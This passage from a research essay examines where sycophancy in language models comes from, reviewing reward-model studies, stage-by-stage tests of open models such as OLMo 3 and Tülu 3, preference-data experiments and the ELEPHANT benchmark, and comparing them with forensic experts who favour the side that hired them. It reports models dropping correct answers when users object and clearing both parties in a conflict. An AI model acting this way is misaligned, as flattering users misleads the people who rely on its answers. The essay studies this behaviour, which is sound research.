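A confident model is therefore harder to push into agreement, but enough pressure can still make it agree unless it never agrees to begin with. Also, p describes the model's behavior after the user has stated a false belief, when a model may agree even if it would otherwise answer correctly. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them, even after stating high confidence.

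### Testing the prediction

To find out how often real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions from standard tests of factual knowledge and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but said they were not sure. In others, the user doubted the model's first answer. The researchers generated 128 answers to each prompt, telling the model to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. They then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to about 7 billion parameters.

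The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The share was similar for all the models and slightly higher when the user doubted an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so these models do not reward agreement in general.

The researchers then tested whether this tilt predicts behavior. They had a different model answer each prompt several times and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. As they increased the number of attempts, agreement became more common on the prompts where the scores favored it and less common on the others, as the theorem predicts. They also found that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 agreed with users' mistakes more often after preference training than before.

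The measurement has some problems. The instruction to support the user probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and reward models may give higher scores to an encouraging tone, as the researchers note. Not every prompt contained a mistake. One asks the model for its favorite color and suggests blue, and it is unclear what a correction would be.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier found mixed effects from Claude 2's reward model. When they used it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During Claude 2's actual preference training, some kinds increased. Sycophancy was already present before that stage, which suggests that earlier training contributes to it too.

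The theorem allows agreement to rise or fall, because the tilt can differ between prompts and even reverse as optimization gets stronger. Suppose agreeing answers all score 1, while a tenth of corrections score 5 and the rest score 0. The average correction scores 0.5, so weak optimization increases agreement. But with a β of 1, the few high-scoring corrections get enough weight that agreement falls.

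### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that training finds the exact best solution, whereas real training stops early and works with a limited model. It also treats every prompt separately, but what a model learns from one conversation affects its behavior in others. The theorem therefore cannot describe the risk that Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise, that rewarding deserved agreement might teach a model to agree when it should not.

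The link from ratings to scores depends on further assumptions, including unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. If raters' choices do not fit the standard formula, a modest preference for agreement can even produce a reward model that favors corrections, as in an example from Shapira and colleagues with only four possible answers.

They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement, a penalty on answers that endorse a false belief. They did not train a model to test it.

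### Replacing human raters with a model

Written grading criteria can reward agreement even when a model replaces the human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

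The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on these instructions, and other copies on instructions that favored the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values endorsed claims inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 percent for the copies trained on the opposites. The first group had the higher rate for all 20 values, and the gap grew steadily during training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10.

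A gap of 3 points is small, and the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to produce a gap. Twenty values picked at random produced differences in both directions. The experiment shows that a grader's instructions can cause sycophancy without anyone asking for it, but not how often this happens at AI companies.

### Pressure without a client

Unlike Arthur Andersen's auditors, who knew which clients they might lose, a model in training doesn't have clients to keep. Each rater judges a few answers, and no single choice has much effect on the reward model, which learns from the average. If a small majority prefers the agreeable answer on a certain kind of question, the reward model learns that preference, and training can turn it into a much larger shift, as in the example where agreement rose from 30 to 54 percent. This can happen even if no rater wants a model that agrees with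 everyone.

The pressure also comes from different people than the ones it affects. A client who wants a clean audit report pushes for it himself and gets the benefit, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT a question gets a model that other people's ratings have already made more agreeable, and may well have preferred a correction. Users' thumbs-up ratings make the two groups overlap more, but the person asking today still has almost no influence over the answer's slant by pressing the button.

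OpenAI's staff were more like auditors when they decided whether to release the update. They had a commercial reason to keep users happy, evidence that users were happy, and a warning from their own experts that was too vague to settle the matter.

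## Open models tested at each stage of training

OpenAI released only finished versions of GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot check how much of its agreeableness came from users' ratings and how much was there already. Some developers publish far more. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo and Tülu models, and Hugging Face, which makes SmolLM3, let anyone download copies of a model saved after each stage of training, along with most of the training data. (Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data is not public.)

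Researchers can put the same questions to the copy of a model saved after each training stage. If the model defers to mistaken users more often after a stage than before it, something in that stage caused the change, because nothing else happened to the model in between. But a test that suits a chat assistant may not suit a base model, which has only been through pretraining and only continues text.

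For preference training, these developers mostly use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. SmolLM3 uses a close variant of DPO. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then have a final training stage that rewards answers for passing an automatic check.

### Scores before and after preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on every saved copy of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters:

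- **Rebuttals.** The model answers a mathematics or medical question, and the user insists on a different answer. The score is the share of correct answers that become wrong.
- **Opinions.** The user describes their background and views, then asks the model to take a side on a related question. The score is the share of replies that take the user's side, so 50 percent is neutral.
- **Advice.** ELEPHANT, a benchmark built from requests for personal advice and posts about personal conflicts, measures how often a model protects the user's self-image.

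| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
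| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

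The 92 percent figure slightly overstates the case, because a model that ignored the user would still score about 50 on the opinions test. Tülu 3 scored 22 points above that as a base model, 35 after fine-tuning and 42 after preference training, so it had 83 percent of its final tilt before preference training and more than half before fine-tuning. Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to validate the feelings of people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong (from 74 to 88 percent), but less likely to accept their account of the situation (from 88 to 71 percent).

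The conclusion still holds fairly well for these models. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3. The largest jump after fine-tuning, 11.7 points on OLMo 3's opinions score, came in the final stage and is hard to attribute to a human preference for flattery.

The overall rebuttal scores fell after fine-tuning, but only because the models gave way much less often on mathematics. On medical questions, all three gave way more often than before, and Tülu 3's rate rose from 61 to 80 percent.

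### Scoring the training data for sycophancy

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which data taught the models to agree. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. For 450 of the opinion questions, the researchers recorded the activations once with the answer that agreed with the user and once with the other answer. The average difference between the two gave them a direction in the activations associated with agreement.

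To check that the direction affected sycophancy, they added it to the final models' activations while the models replied to 20 people who had bad ideas, such as proposing marriage during a friend's wedding vows. Another model rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average rating rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for OLMo 3. Then they ran samples of training data through each final model and measured how far the activations pointed in that direction.

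Fine-tuning and preference examples had similar average scores in SmolLM3. Preference examples scored higher on average in OLMo 3, and fine-tuning examples scored higher in Tülu 3. But each model was trained on far more fine-tuning examples than preference examples (about 43 times as many for SmolLM3, 17 for OLMo 3 and 7 for Tülu 3), and in all three the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning.

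This does not prove that the fine-tuning data caused the sycophancy, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Oddly, the highest-scoring data for OLMo 3 was a set of arithmetic problems about invented characters, including a Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows to check a news report. The researchers noticed that high-scoring examples tended to contain named people and cheerful words, so the score may partly measure a warm, personal style.

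Counting examples is also a doubtful way to compare the two stages. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate each answer, whereas DPO teaches it the difference between two answers. In all three models, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones. A small number of pairs that differ in the same way could have a large effect. Settling the question would require retraining a model without the suspect data.

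### Firmness, push and flip

A model that changes its answer when a user suggests another may be easily influenced, or it may have been unsure of its original answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 saved copies of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five families, on multiple-choice questions. They measured the probability the model gave each answer letter rather than reading its reply. They did this with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question.

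They define three quantities, where ln is the natural logarithm:

- Firmness = ln(probability of the model's own answer) − ln(probability of the suggested answer), before the suggestion.
- Push = firmness − the same difference after the suggestion.
- A flip happens when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, so the push has to be at least as large as the firmness.

Suppose a suggestion gives two models the same push of 1.5, which divides the odds in favor of each model's own answer by about 4.5. The first model initially gave its own answer a probability of 50 percent and the suggested answer 25 percent, a firmness of 0.69. Its odds fall from 2:1 to less than even, so it switches to the suggested answer. The second model initially gave its own answer 90 percent and the suggested answer 2 percent, a firmness of 3.81. Its odds fall from 45:1 to about 10:1, so it keeps its answer,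 although the suggestion influenced it just as much.

Training after the base stage made the models between two and twenty times firmer, without a matching gain in accuracy. They therefore flipped less often than their base models when the suggestion came with the question, even though the suggestion pushed them no less. This would look like an improvement on a test that counts only flips, but firmer models are also less likely to change a wrong answer when the user is right.

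### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

Every base model already gave more weight to some sources than others. A professor's claim influenced it more than the same claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each of five pairs of base and released models, on each of four sets of questions. The difference went in the same direction in the base and released models in 196 of the 200 cases.

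Much of this push has little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" only mentions B, yet it produced between half and all of the push that a professor's claim did. In the base models, a claim from a professor or the user produced only about one unit more push than this mention. Later training raised this difference to between two and four units in three of the families and left it roughly unchanged in the two that start from Llama 3.1.

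The results were different when the objection came after the model had answered. The user now said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no other answer. The researchers sorted the questions into fifths by firmness. The base models they could test dropped correct answers at most 20 percent of the time in each fifth, except for Qwen2.5 on its two least firm fifths. In the firmest fifth, they almost never dropped a correct answer. Every version with later training dropped correct answers more often than its base model at the same firmness. The released models dropped them more than half the time on the least firm fifth, and between 6 and 52 percent of the time on the firmest.

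This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, while it grew at every stage in OLMo 2.

When the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", the models with later training switched to B on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12 to 52 percent when the same sentence came before the question. At every stage after the base model, OLMo 2 switched on even its firmest answers, without exception. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's opinion as evidence would give up a doubtful answer more readily than a firm one. The released Qwen2.5 came closer to that pattern, switching on nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

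### Why base models look yielding in one study and steady in the other

The base models Yang and colleagues tested gave up 59 to 78 percent of their correct answers, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' findings. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording of the rebuttals. Every rebuttal in Yang and colleagues' test names a wrong answer, and most add support for it, such as a claim to expertise, an argument or an invented journal article. Half of the rebuttals also come before the question, so they test whether a model defers to a claim, which Yao and colleagues also found base models do.

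Results for Llama 3.1, the one base model in both studies, support this. In Yao and colleagues' test, it mostly kept its answer after a bare objection but switched about half the time when the user named another answer. In Yang and colleagues' test, it gave way 59 percent of the time.

The format may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues gave base models a plain transcript that ends with the label "Revised Answer:". A model that predicts the next piece of text can be expected to follow that label with a different answer. Yao and colleagues put base models into the chat format of their released versions, without that label. They found that the chat format made little difference when the suggestion came with the question, but neither study tested the effect of the label.

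Scoring differed too. Yang and colleagues had another model judge whether each written answer was correct. A base model that solves a mathematics problem once may well fail on a second attempt without any pressure, and the protocol has no round in which the user simply asks again. Yao and colleagues counted a reply only if the model still answered with a letter, which excluded OLMo 2's base model, so their results could describe only the better-behaved base models. They also cite Genadi and colleagues, who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up their answers about half the time after a bare challenge, so the finding that base models resist a bare challenge is uncertain.

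### Evidence for a later origin

Two other studies from 2026 trace sycophancy to the stages after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and released models from five families on questions with a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact or a false record of the model's own earlier answer. The released version of Llama 3.1 abandoned a correct answer to follow the cue about 5,950 times, compared with 11 times for the base model. Three other families showed the same pattern, but the base Qwen2.5 model switched away from correct answers more often than the released one.

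Gupta and colleagues attribute this susceptibility to alignment tuning, by which they mean all training after the base stage. Only the OLMo 2 results show which part of that training was responsible. When given the cue, the base model changed 5.3 percent of the answers it had gotten right without it. That share rose to 57.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning, the largest change at any stage. This is evidence against preference training as the main source.

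The study does conflict with Yao and colleagues on one point. Yao and colleagues' base models flipped more often than the released ones when the suggestion came with the question, while most of Gupta and colleagues' base models hardly flipped at all. Yao and colleagues regard the findings as compatible, because a base model can be influenced by a claim without changing its answer. Gupta and colleagues found a clear trace of the user's suggestion in the base models' activations, and hardly any trace of the other cues. But that doesn't explain why the flip rates went in opposite directions.

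The stronger evidence that preference training increases deference comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly and followed each with one of 11 objections. OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent after preference training.

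Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points between the same two copies of OLMo 3. The two studies used different objections, which may explain the smaller rise. Most of Blank and colleagues' objections were short, and none named another answer. A fine-tuned model that already gives way to 60 percent of forceful rebuttals has less room to get worse than one that gives way to 12 percent of mild ones.

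#### Preference pairs with no flattery in them

Blank and colleagues then looked for the cause in the preference data. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The student is meant to learn from the difference in quality, but the large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give up a correct answer when a user objected.

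With pairs like these, DPO in effect rewards an answer according to ln(probability that the first model would write it / probability that the second would). It therefore rewards any trait more common in the first model's answers, including habits that nobody meant to teach. Blank and colleagues predicted from this that the student's sycophancy would depend on ln(sC / sR), where sC and sR are the rates at which the models that write the chosen and rejected answers give way. This value is about 3.1 for the two Qwen models, zero when both models are equally sycophantic, and negative when the more sycophantic model writes the rejected answers.

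The researchers trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 with different pairs of writers, and this quantity accounted for about 76 percent of the variation in how often the students gave way. With the original Qwen pairs alone, the rate was 35 percent. When they swapped the labels, so that DPO favored the small model's answers, it was 0.6 percent. This is the most direct evidence in the four studies, because the researchers changed the training and measured the result.

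OLMo 3's preference pairs contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. Only 4 percent of them were conversations with more than one exchange, and the researchers found no case of a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer only 10.6 percent of the time, so the data appeared to discourage agreement with mistaken users. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce sycophancy, which suggests that the influence was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

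Tülu 3's developers had a GPT model choose between answers from a varied pool of models, and the official version of Tülu 3 gave way slightly less often after preference training than before. When Blank and colleagues retrained it on answers from the two Qwen models, it gave way more than twice as often. They suggest drawing chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

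### How much to blame preference training

Preference training does not create deference from nothing in these models. Base models already give weight to a user's claim, and the habit of dropping an answer when the user objects is usually present after supervised fine-tuning. There is good evidence that preference training can make deference worse, but whether it does depends on the data. Yang and colleagues, Blank and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues all found that after preference training, OLMo models gave way to objections more often and Tülu 3 gave way less often.

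These studies provide much less evidence for or against Sharma and colleagues' explanation that people prefer agreeable answers and training amplifies this preference. OLMo 3's pairs came from models, and the sycophancy spread without any rater favoring it. None of the four studies trained a model on live users' ratings, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up signal, or optimized heavily against a reward model. The models tested stage by stage had at most 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues included models with up to 72 billion, but compared only the base and released versions of those.

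A behavior may also come from somewhere other than the training stage where it first appears. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. A small model could therefore pick up deference in fine-tuning by imitating an assistant that had learned it from human raters. Something similar might explain Qwen2.5's unusual base model, since its developers used earlier Qwen assistants to write some of its pretraining data. Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

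These findings don't rule out the GPT-4o update as a cause of increased sycophancy. Both versions of the model that OpenAI compared had been through supervised fine-tuning, and the newer one was more sycophantic. Fine-tuning may even have made the increase easier to cause, because optimization can only amplify agreement that a model already sometimes produces.

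## Forensic experts and chatbots tested by switching the side they serve

Yao and colleagues measured how much a suggestion changes a model's answers by asking the same question with and without it. Psychologists have tested paid experts in a similar way, by giving them the same files and changing only which side seemed to have hired them.

About twenty American states have laws that allow them to hold a sex offender in a mental hospital after he has served his sentence, if he seems likely to offend again. Courts in these cases routinely rely on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The state and the defense often hire one expert each, and both score the same man on the same instruments. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier finding that the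 state's experts reported much higher scores than the defense's. Adversarial allegiance is the tendency of expert witnesses to reach findings that favor the side that hired them.

### Scoring the same offenders for either side

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether being hired by one side is enough to cause such a difference. They offered experts free training in two instruments in return for scoring offender files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 experts from 15 states signed up, and 108 returned about three weeks later for the paid work. The experts believed this work was part of a large legal case.

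Each expert first spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who was working for the researchers. He told half of them that he was with the prosecution and the other half that he was with the defense. When posing as a defense lawyer, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. When posing as a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were a select group, more likely than others to reoffend. He also hinted at more work if the consultation went well. The experts earned $400 whichever side they thought they were on, and only four guessed that they were being deceived.

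All of them scored the same cases. The files contained real court, police and prison records, earlier psychological evaluations, and an interview transcript that the researchers had made up. The experts used two instruments:

- The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) measures psychopathic traits. It has 20 items worth up to 2 points each, and some of them call for a judgment of character, such as whether the person is glib or superficially charming.
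- The Static-99R estimates the risk of another sexual offense, mostly from facts in the record, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions. The highest possible score is 12.

| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in the three main cases | Prosecution's experts about 3 points higher | Same direction, but smaller |
| Opposing pairs in which the prosecution's expert scored more than two standard errors higher | 29% | 18 to 20% |
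| Cases with a clear difference | Three of four | One of four |

The researchers included a fourth case, a man with very few psychopathic traits, to see whether scores near the bottom of the scale would still shift. They shifted less, because the defense's experts could hardly score him lower.

The case-by-case counts for the Static-99R come from a blog summary of the study, reproduced in RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). Murrie and colleagues report effect sizes of up to d = 0.85, where d is the gap between the two sides' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a side. At 0.85, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the side made no difference.

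A 3-point gap can matter to the offender, because 30 is the usual cutoff for psychopathy on the PCL-R. But the side an expert worked for was far from the only thing that affected the scores. In one case, scores ranged from about 12 to 35 among the prosecution's experts and from about 17 to 34 among the defense's.

That spread also affects how to read the 29 percent. Two standard errors on the PCL-R is about 6 points, and Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that a gap that large in the prosecution's favor should occur in fewer than 3 percent of pairs. This benchmark is based on the instrument's normal error, but the experts disagreed with each other more than that. If the differences between opposing experts follow a bell curve with an average of 3 points, and 29 percent of them are above 6, their standard deviation is about 5.4 points. With the same spread and no allegiance, about 13 percent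 of pairs would still differ by more than 6 points in that direction. By this rough estimate, allegiance doubled the number of large gaps in the prosecution's favor, which is a big effect but much smaller than the tenfold increase implied by the 3 percent benchmark.

### Why the more subjective instrument moved more

An expert who wants to see an offender as dangerous can raise the offender's PCL-R score without misreporting anything. If he reads a confident answer in the interview as glib and rounds up two other doubtful items, the total rises by 3 points and each decision looks defensible. He has little room to interpret a man's age. Palo Alto University similarly attributes the difference between the instruments to the PCL-R's reliance on clinical inference. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts the same pattern.

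Static-99R scores still favored the side that seemed to be paying, despite the instrument's structure. Experts also have to interpret a score after calculating it, and a study by Chevalier and colleagues found that experts reported and interpreted the scores differently depending on which side usually hired them.

### Did the lawyers simply choose friendly experts?

Differences between experts in real trials could have several causes besides allegiance. A lawyer may look for an expert known to give high scores, an expert may accept work only from the side she sympathizes with, and a lawyer who gets an unwelcome report may decide not to call its author as a witness. Each would produce lopsided testimony even if no expert changed a score to suit a client. Field studies include only experts who got through this selection, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from selection. Murrie and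 Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, give this as their reason for running a true experiment.

The researchers randomly assigned experts to sides, and nobody threw out unfavorable reports. According to Pacific Standard, the scores did not depend on an expert's experience, specialty or attitude toward sex offenders. The researchers also could not trace the effect to a few extremely biased people, or find anything that distinguished the experts whose scores shifted from the rest.

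The experiment shows that allegiance exists, but it doesn't rule out selection. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whose requests they would accept in capital cases. She also measured their support for the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Would accept work from | Number | Average support for the death penalty |
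|---|---|---|
| The defense, the prosecution or the court | 140 | 3.33 |
| The defense only, or the defense and the court | 18 | 2.04 |
| The court only | 6 | 3.24 |
| Nobody | 42 | 2.69 |
| The prosecution only, or the prosecution and the court | 0 | – |

Strong opponents of the death penalty were more likely to work only for the defense or to refuse such cases, so their views are less common among those who testify. However, a prosecutor could draw on the 140 psychologists who would work for anyone, and a defense lawyer on the same 140 plus 18 others. Average support for the death penalty was 3.33 in the prosecutor's pool and about 3.18 in the defense lawyer's, a very small difference on a nine-point scale. If selection matters much in these cases, it is probably because lawyers choose carefully within the pool. The survey could not measure that, and only 351 of the 962 psychologists Neal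 contacted completed it.

The experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show which side's experts shifted their scores. It also changed the lawyer's remarks, his hint of future work and the fact of having a side all at once. An expert might have taken the prosecutor's claim that his cases were a select group as information about risk. That claim should not affect whether a man is glib, but it could affect how an expert scores a doubtful item.

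Murrie and colleagues argue that the experiment put less pressure on experts to favor their side than real cases do, since in a real case an expert may work with a lawyer for weeks or months and choose which other people to interview. But these experts also did not face cross-examination, and experts who expect it may score more carefully. Hiding the client's identity from experts would remove the cue to favor one side, though this is easier to do in an experiment than in a trial.

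### Later experiments with expert witnesses

The evidence since 2013 is mixed. Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter gave 100 experts on witness suggestibility a police interview with a 5-year-old girl, an alleged victim of sexual abuse. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarizes the results, but its title reverses the finding. The experts' planned testimony only favored the side that hired them when the interview was reasonably good. When the police had asked badly leading questions, experts on both sides concentrated on the flaws.

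This fits the idea that bias needs room for judgment, and most real interviews are probably neither excellent nor terrible. The side the experts served affected which points they planned to talk about, but it had no significant effect on how they rated the child's accuracy or the quality of the interview. A jury might still be misled, because it hears those points.

A group in Germany later found nearly the same split. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, had 159 psychologists and psychology students read an ambiguous case of alleged child sexual abuse. They told participants that the defense, the court or the alleged victim's lawyer had retained them. Participants rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100 and picked the evidence they found most compelling, which the researchers scored from −1 (all favoring the defense)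 to +1 (all favoring the alleged victim).

| Retained by | Credibility rating | Evidence selected |
|---|---|---|
| The alleged victim's lawyer | 27 | −0.69 |
| The court | 28 | −0.75 |
| The defense | 20 | −0.88 |

(These are averages across the two evaluation methods in the experiment. One was a structured way of comparing hypotheses, which did not significantly reduce the bias.)

The difference in ratings was not significant (p = 0.060) and the difference in evidence barely was (p = 0.047), so the two results are about equally strong. The experiment had fewer than the planned 206 participants because the researchers could not find enough people who knew how experts assess credibility.

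German experts have to rule out other explanations before they call an accusation credible, so all three groups gave low ratings. As in Murrie's fourth case, that left little room for the defense's experts to go lower. Over half of the participants were also enrolled in academic programs. They earned a €5 or €7 voucher for an online survey, whereas Murrie's experts thought they were scoring real offenders for a client who might hire them again.

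Two earlier groups used the same letters from the defense and the prosecution to give participants a side. According to Otzipka and Volbert, Sauerland and colleagues produced allegiance this way but Arbiyah and colleagues did not, so the letters evidently don't have a reliable effect in the laboratory. No one seems to have repeated the original experiment on working experts. Boccaccini doubted that he could repeat it with them, because they would no longer believe him after the deception. In Canada, two groups found that PCL-R scores in real cases also differed according to whether the prosecution, the court or the defense had appointed the expert. Those studies cannot rule out selection, but they suggest that the gap isn't limited to Texas.

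### Retelling a conflict from the other party's side

Researchers can assign a side to a chatbot much more easily than to a psychiatrist, because they only have to change who is asking. The ELEPHANT benchmark, which Yang and colleagues used at each stage of training, does this with arguments between friends, relatives and partners.

The benchmark uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers vote, and the usual verdicts are "You're the asshole" and "Not the asshole". *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, which used posts by people the forum had condemned. Eight models absolved these people 42 percent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 18 to 65 percent.

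This result could mean that the models flatter people, or that their moral standards differ from Reddit's. In one example, a user had left bags of trash on a tree branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called his intention to clean up commendable. Someone who thinks the park should have provided bins might sincerely agree.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, therefore added a paired test. They took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be at fault and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the point of view of the other person, who was at fault. The model under test saw each version separately and could answer only that the writer was or was not in the wrong. Its score is the share of pairs in which it cleared both people. Whatever its moral standards, a model should not clear both, because clearing one person implies that the other is at fault.

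On average, the 11 models absolved both parties in 48 percent of the pairs. In one pair, a daughter refused to help her mother after an argument in which the mother called her young and stupid. Gemini sided with the daughter in both versions, while GPT-4o told both the mother and the daughter that they were not in the wrong.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this paired test the clearest of ELEPHANT's measures of excessive accommodation, for the same reason. The other measures check a single reply for features such as validation of the user's feelings, so they can penalize ordinary kindness. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a rival test, found that replies written to be as cold as possible passed ELEPHANT's reply scorers, although most of them failed its own measure of appropriate validation. *FIGS* criticizes only the reply scorers and describes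 the paired test as a more direct measure of whether endorsement depends on the user.

#### Problems with the rewritten stories

Murrie's experts all read the same files, whereas ELEPHANT's models read two different versions of a story, and an automatic rewrite can lose the facts that made someone guilty. In an audit for a student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52 percent of the flipped posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones reduced the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Wang also found that DeepSeek's R1, which reasons before it answers, absolved both parties less often than DeepSeek's V3 (49 percent compared with 66 percent).

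Even a faithful rewrite is one party's account. People who describe their own quarrels leave things out and explain their motives sympathetically, so a reader who hears only that account may reasonably absolve its author. Cheng and colleagues write that humans would endorse only one side. That is true of someone who knows both stories, but less obviously of someone who hears one of them from a friend. The experiments with law students suggest that people's judgments also shift when they are on a side, even when they have the whole file.

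Another difficulty is that a model may be lenient. One that absolved the author at random 69 percent of the time, regardless of the user's view, would absolve both parties in about 48 percent of pairs (0.69 × 0.69). The forum allows for conflicts in which nobody is in the wrong, but the test's two permitted answers do not.

Telling the same story in the third person, with one added line where the user says which of the two people they are, would avoid losing details. It would also be much closer to what Murrie and colleagues did.

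### A fixed lean or a shift toward the asker

A fixed lean is a tendency to favor one kind of answer whoever is asking, such as leniency toward everyone. Some of the disagreement among forensic experts comes from fixed leans. Murrie and Boccaccini describe evaluators who differ regardless of which side hired them, and the blog summary reports that some gave higher PCL-R scores in every case.

Political slant is a fixed lean too. Neal's forensic psychologists averaged about 3.2 on support for the death penalty, compared with 4.8 in a combined sample of 2,849 other people who filled in the same questionnaire and 4.1 among those with postgraduate education. A profession can therefore lean one way before anyone hires its members, though Neal measured the psychologists' opinions, not what they wrote in their reports.

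In *Partisan Professionals* (2021), Elisabeth Kempf and Margarita Tsoutsoura matched credit analysts, who rate how likely companies are to repay their debts, with American voter records. Analysts who did not belong to the president's party lowered ratings more often than colleagues from the president's party who were rating the same company in the same quarter, so differences in company finances cannot explain the gap. The two groups also diverged sharply around the 2016 election, when the presidency changed parties. This makes it less likely that the gap comes from a fixed difference in temperament, such as Democrats being more pessimistic.

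This looks different from allegiance. Companies usually pay for their own ratings, so a Democrat and a Republican rating the same company have the same client and the same reason to please it. They probably differed in how they saw the economy under that president. Unlike Murrie and colleagues, Kempf and Tsoutsoura could not assign people to a party at random, but they observed analysts doing their real jobs.

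#### Splitting the two with four scores

Suppose an assistant marks two political essays out of 10, one left-wing and one right-wing. Each essay comes once from a user who mentions being on the left and once from a user who mentions being on the right. These invented marks contain both kinds of bias:

| | Left-wing essay | Right-wing essay |
|---|---|---|
| User on the left | 8 | 5 |
| User on the right | 7 | 6 |

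Averaged across users, the left-wing essay scores 7.5 and the right-wing essay 5.5, so the fixed lean is 2 points to the left.

The shift toward the asker is the average mark when the essay matches the user's politics minus the average when it doesn't. The matching marks, 8 and 6, average 7, and the others, 5 and 7, average 6, so the shift is 1 point.

Someone has to decide what marks the essays deserve before calling the lean a bias. If the left-wing essay really is 2 points better, the assistant has no lean and has marked the essays correctly. The shift can be called a bias without that decision, because each essay appears once among the matching marks and once among the others, so its quality cancels out, as the true award did in the lawsuit experiments.

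Both users also have the same average mark, 6.5. A higher average for one would mean the assistant was more generous to that user in general, which is a third kind of difference.

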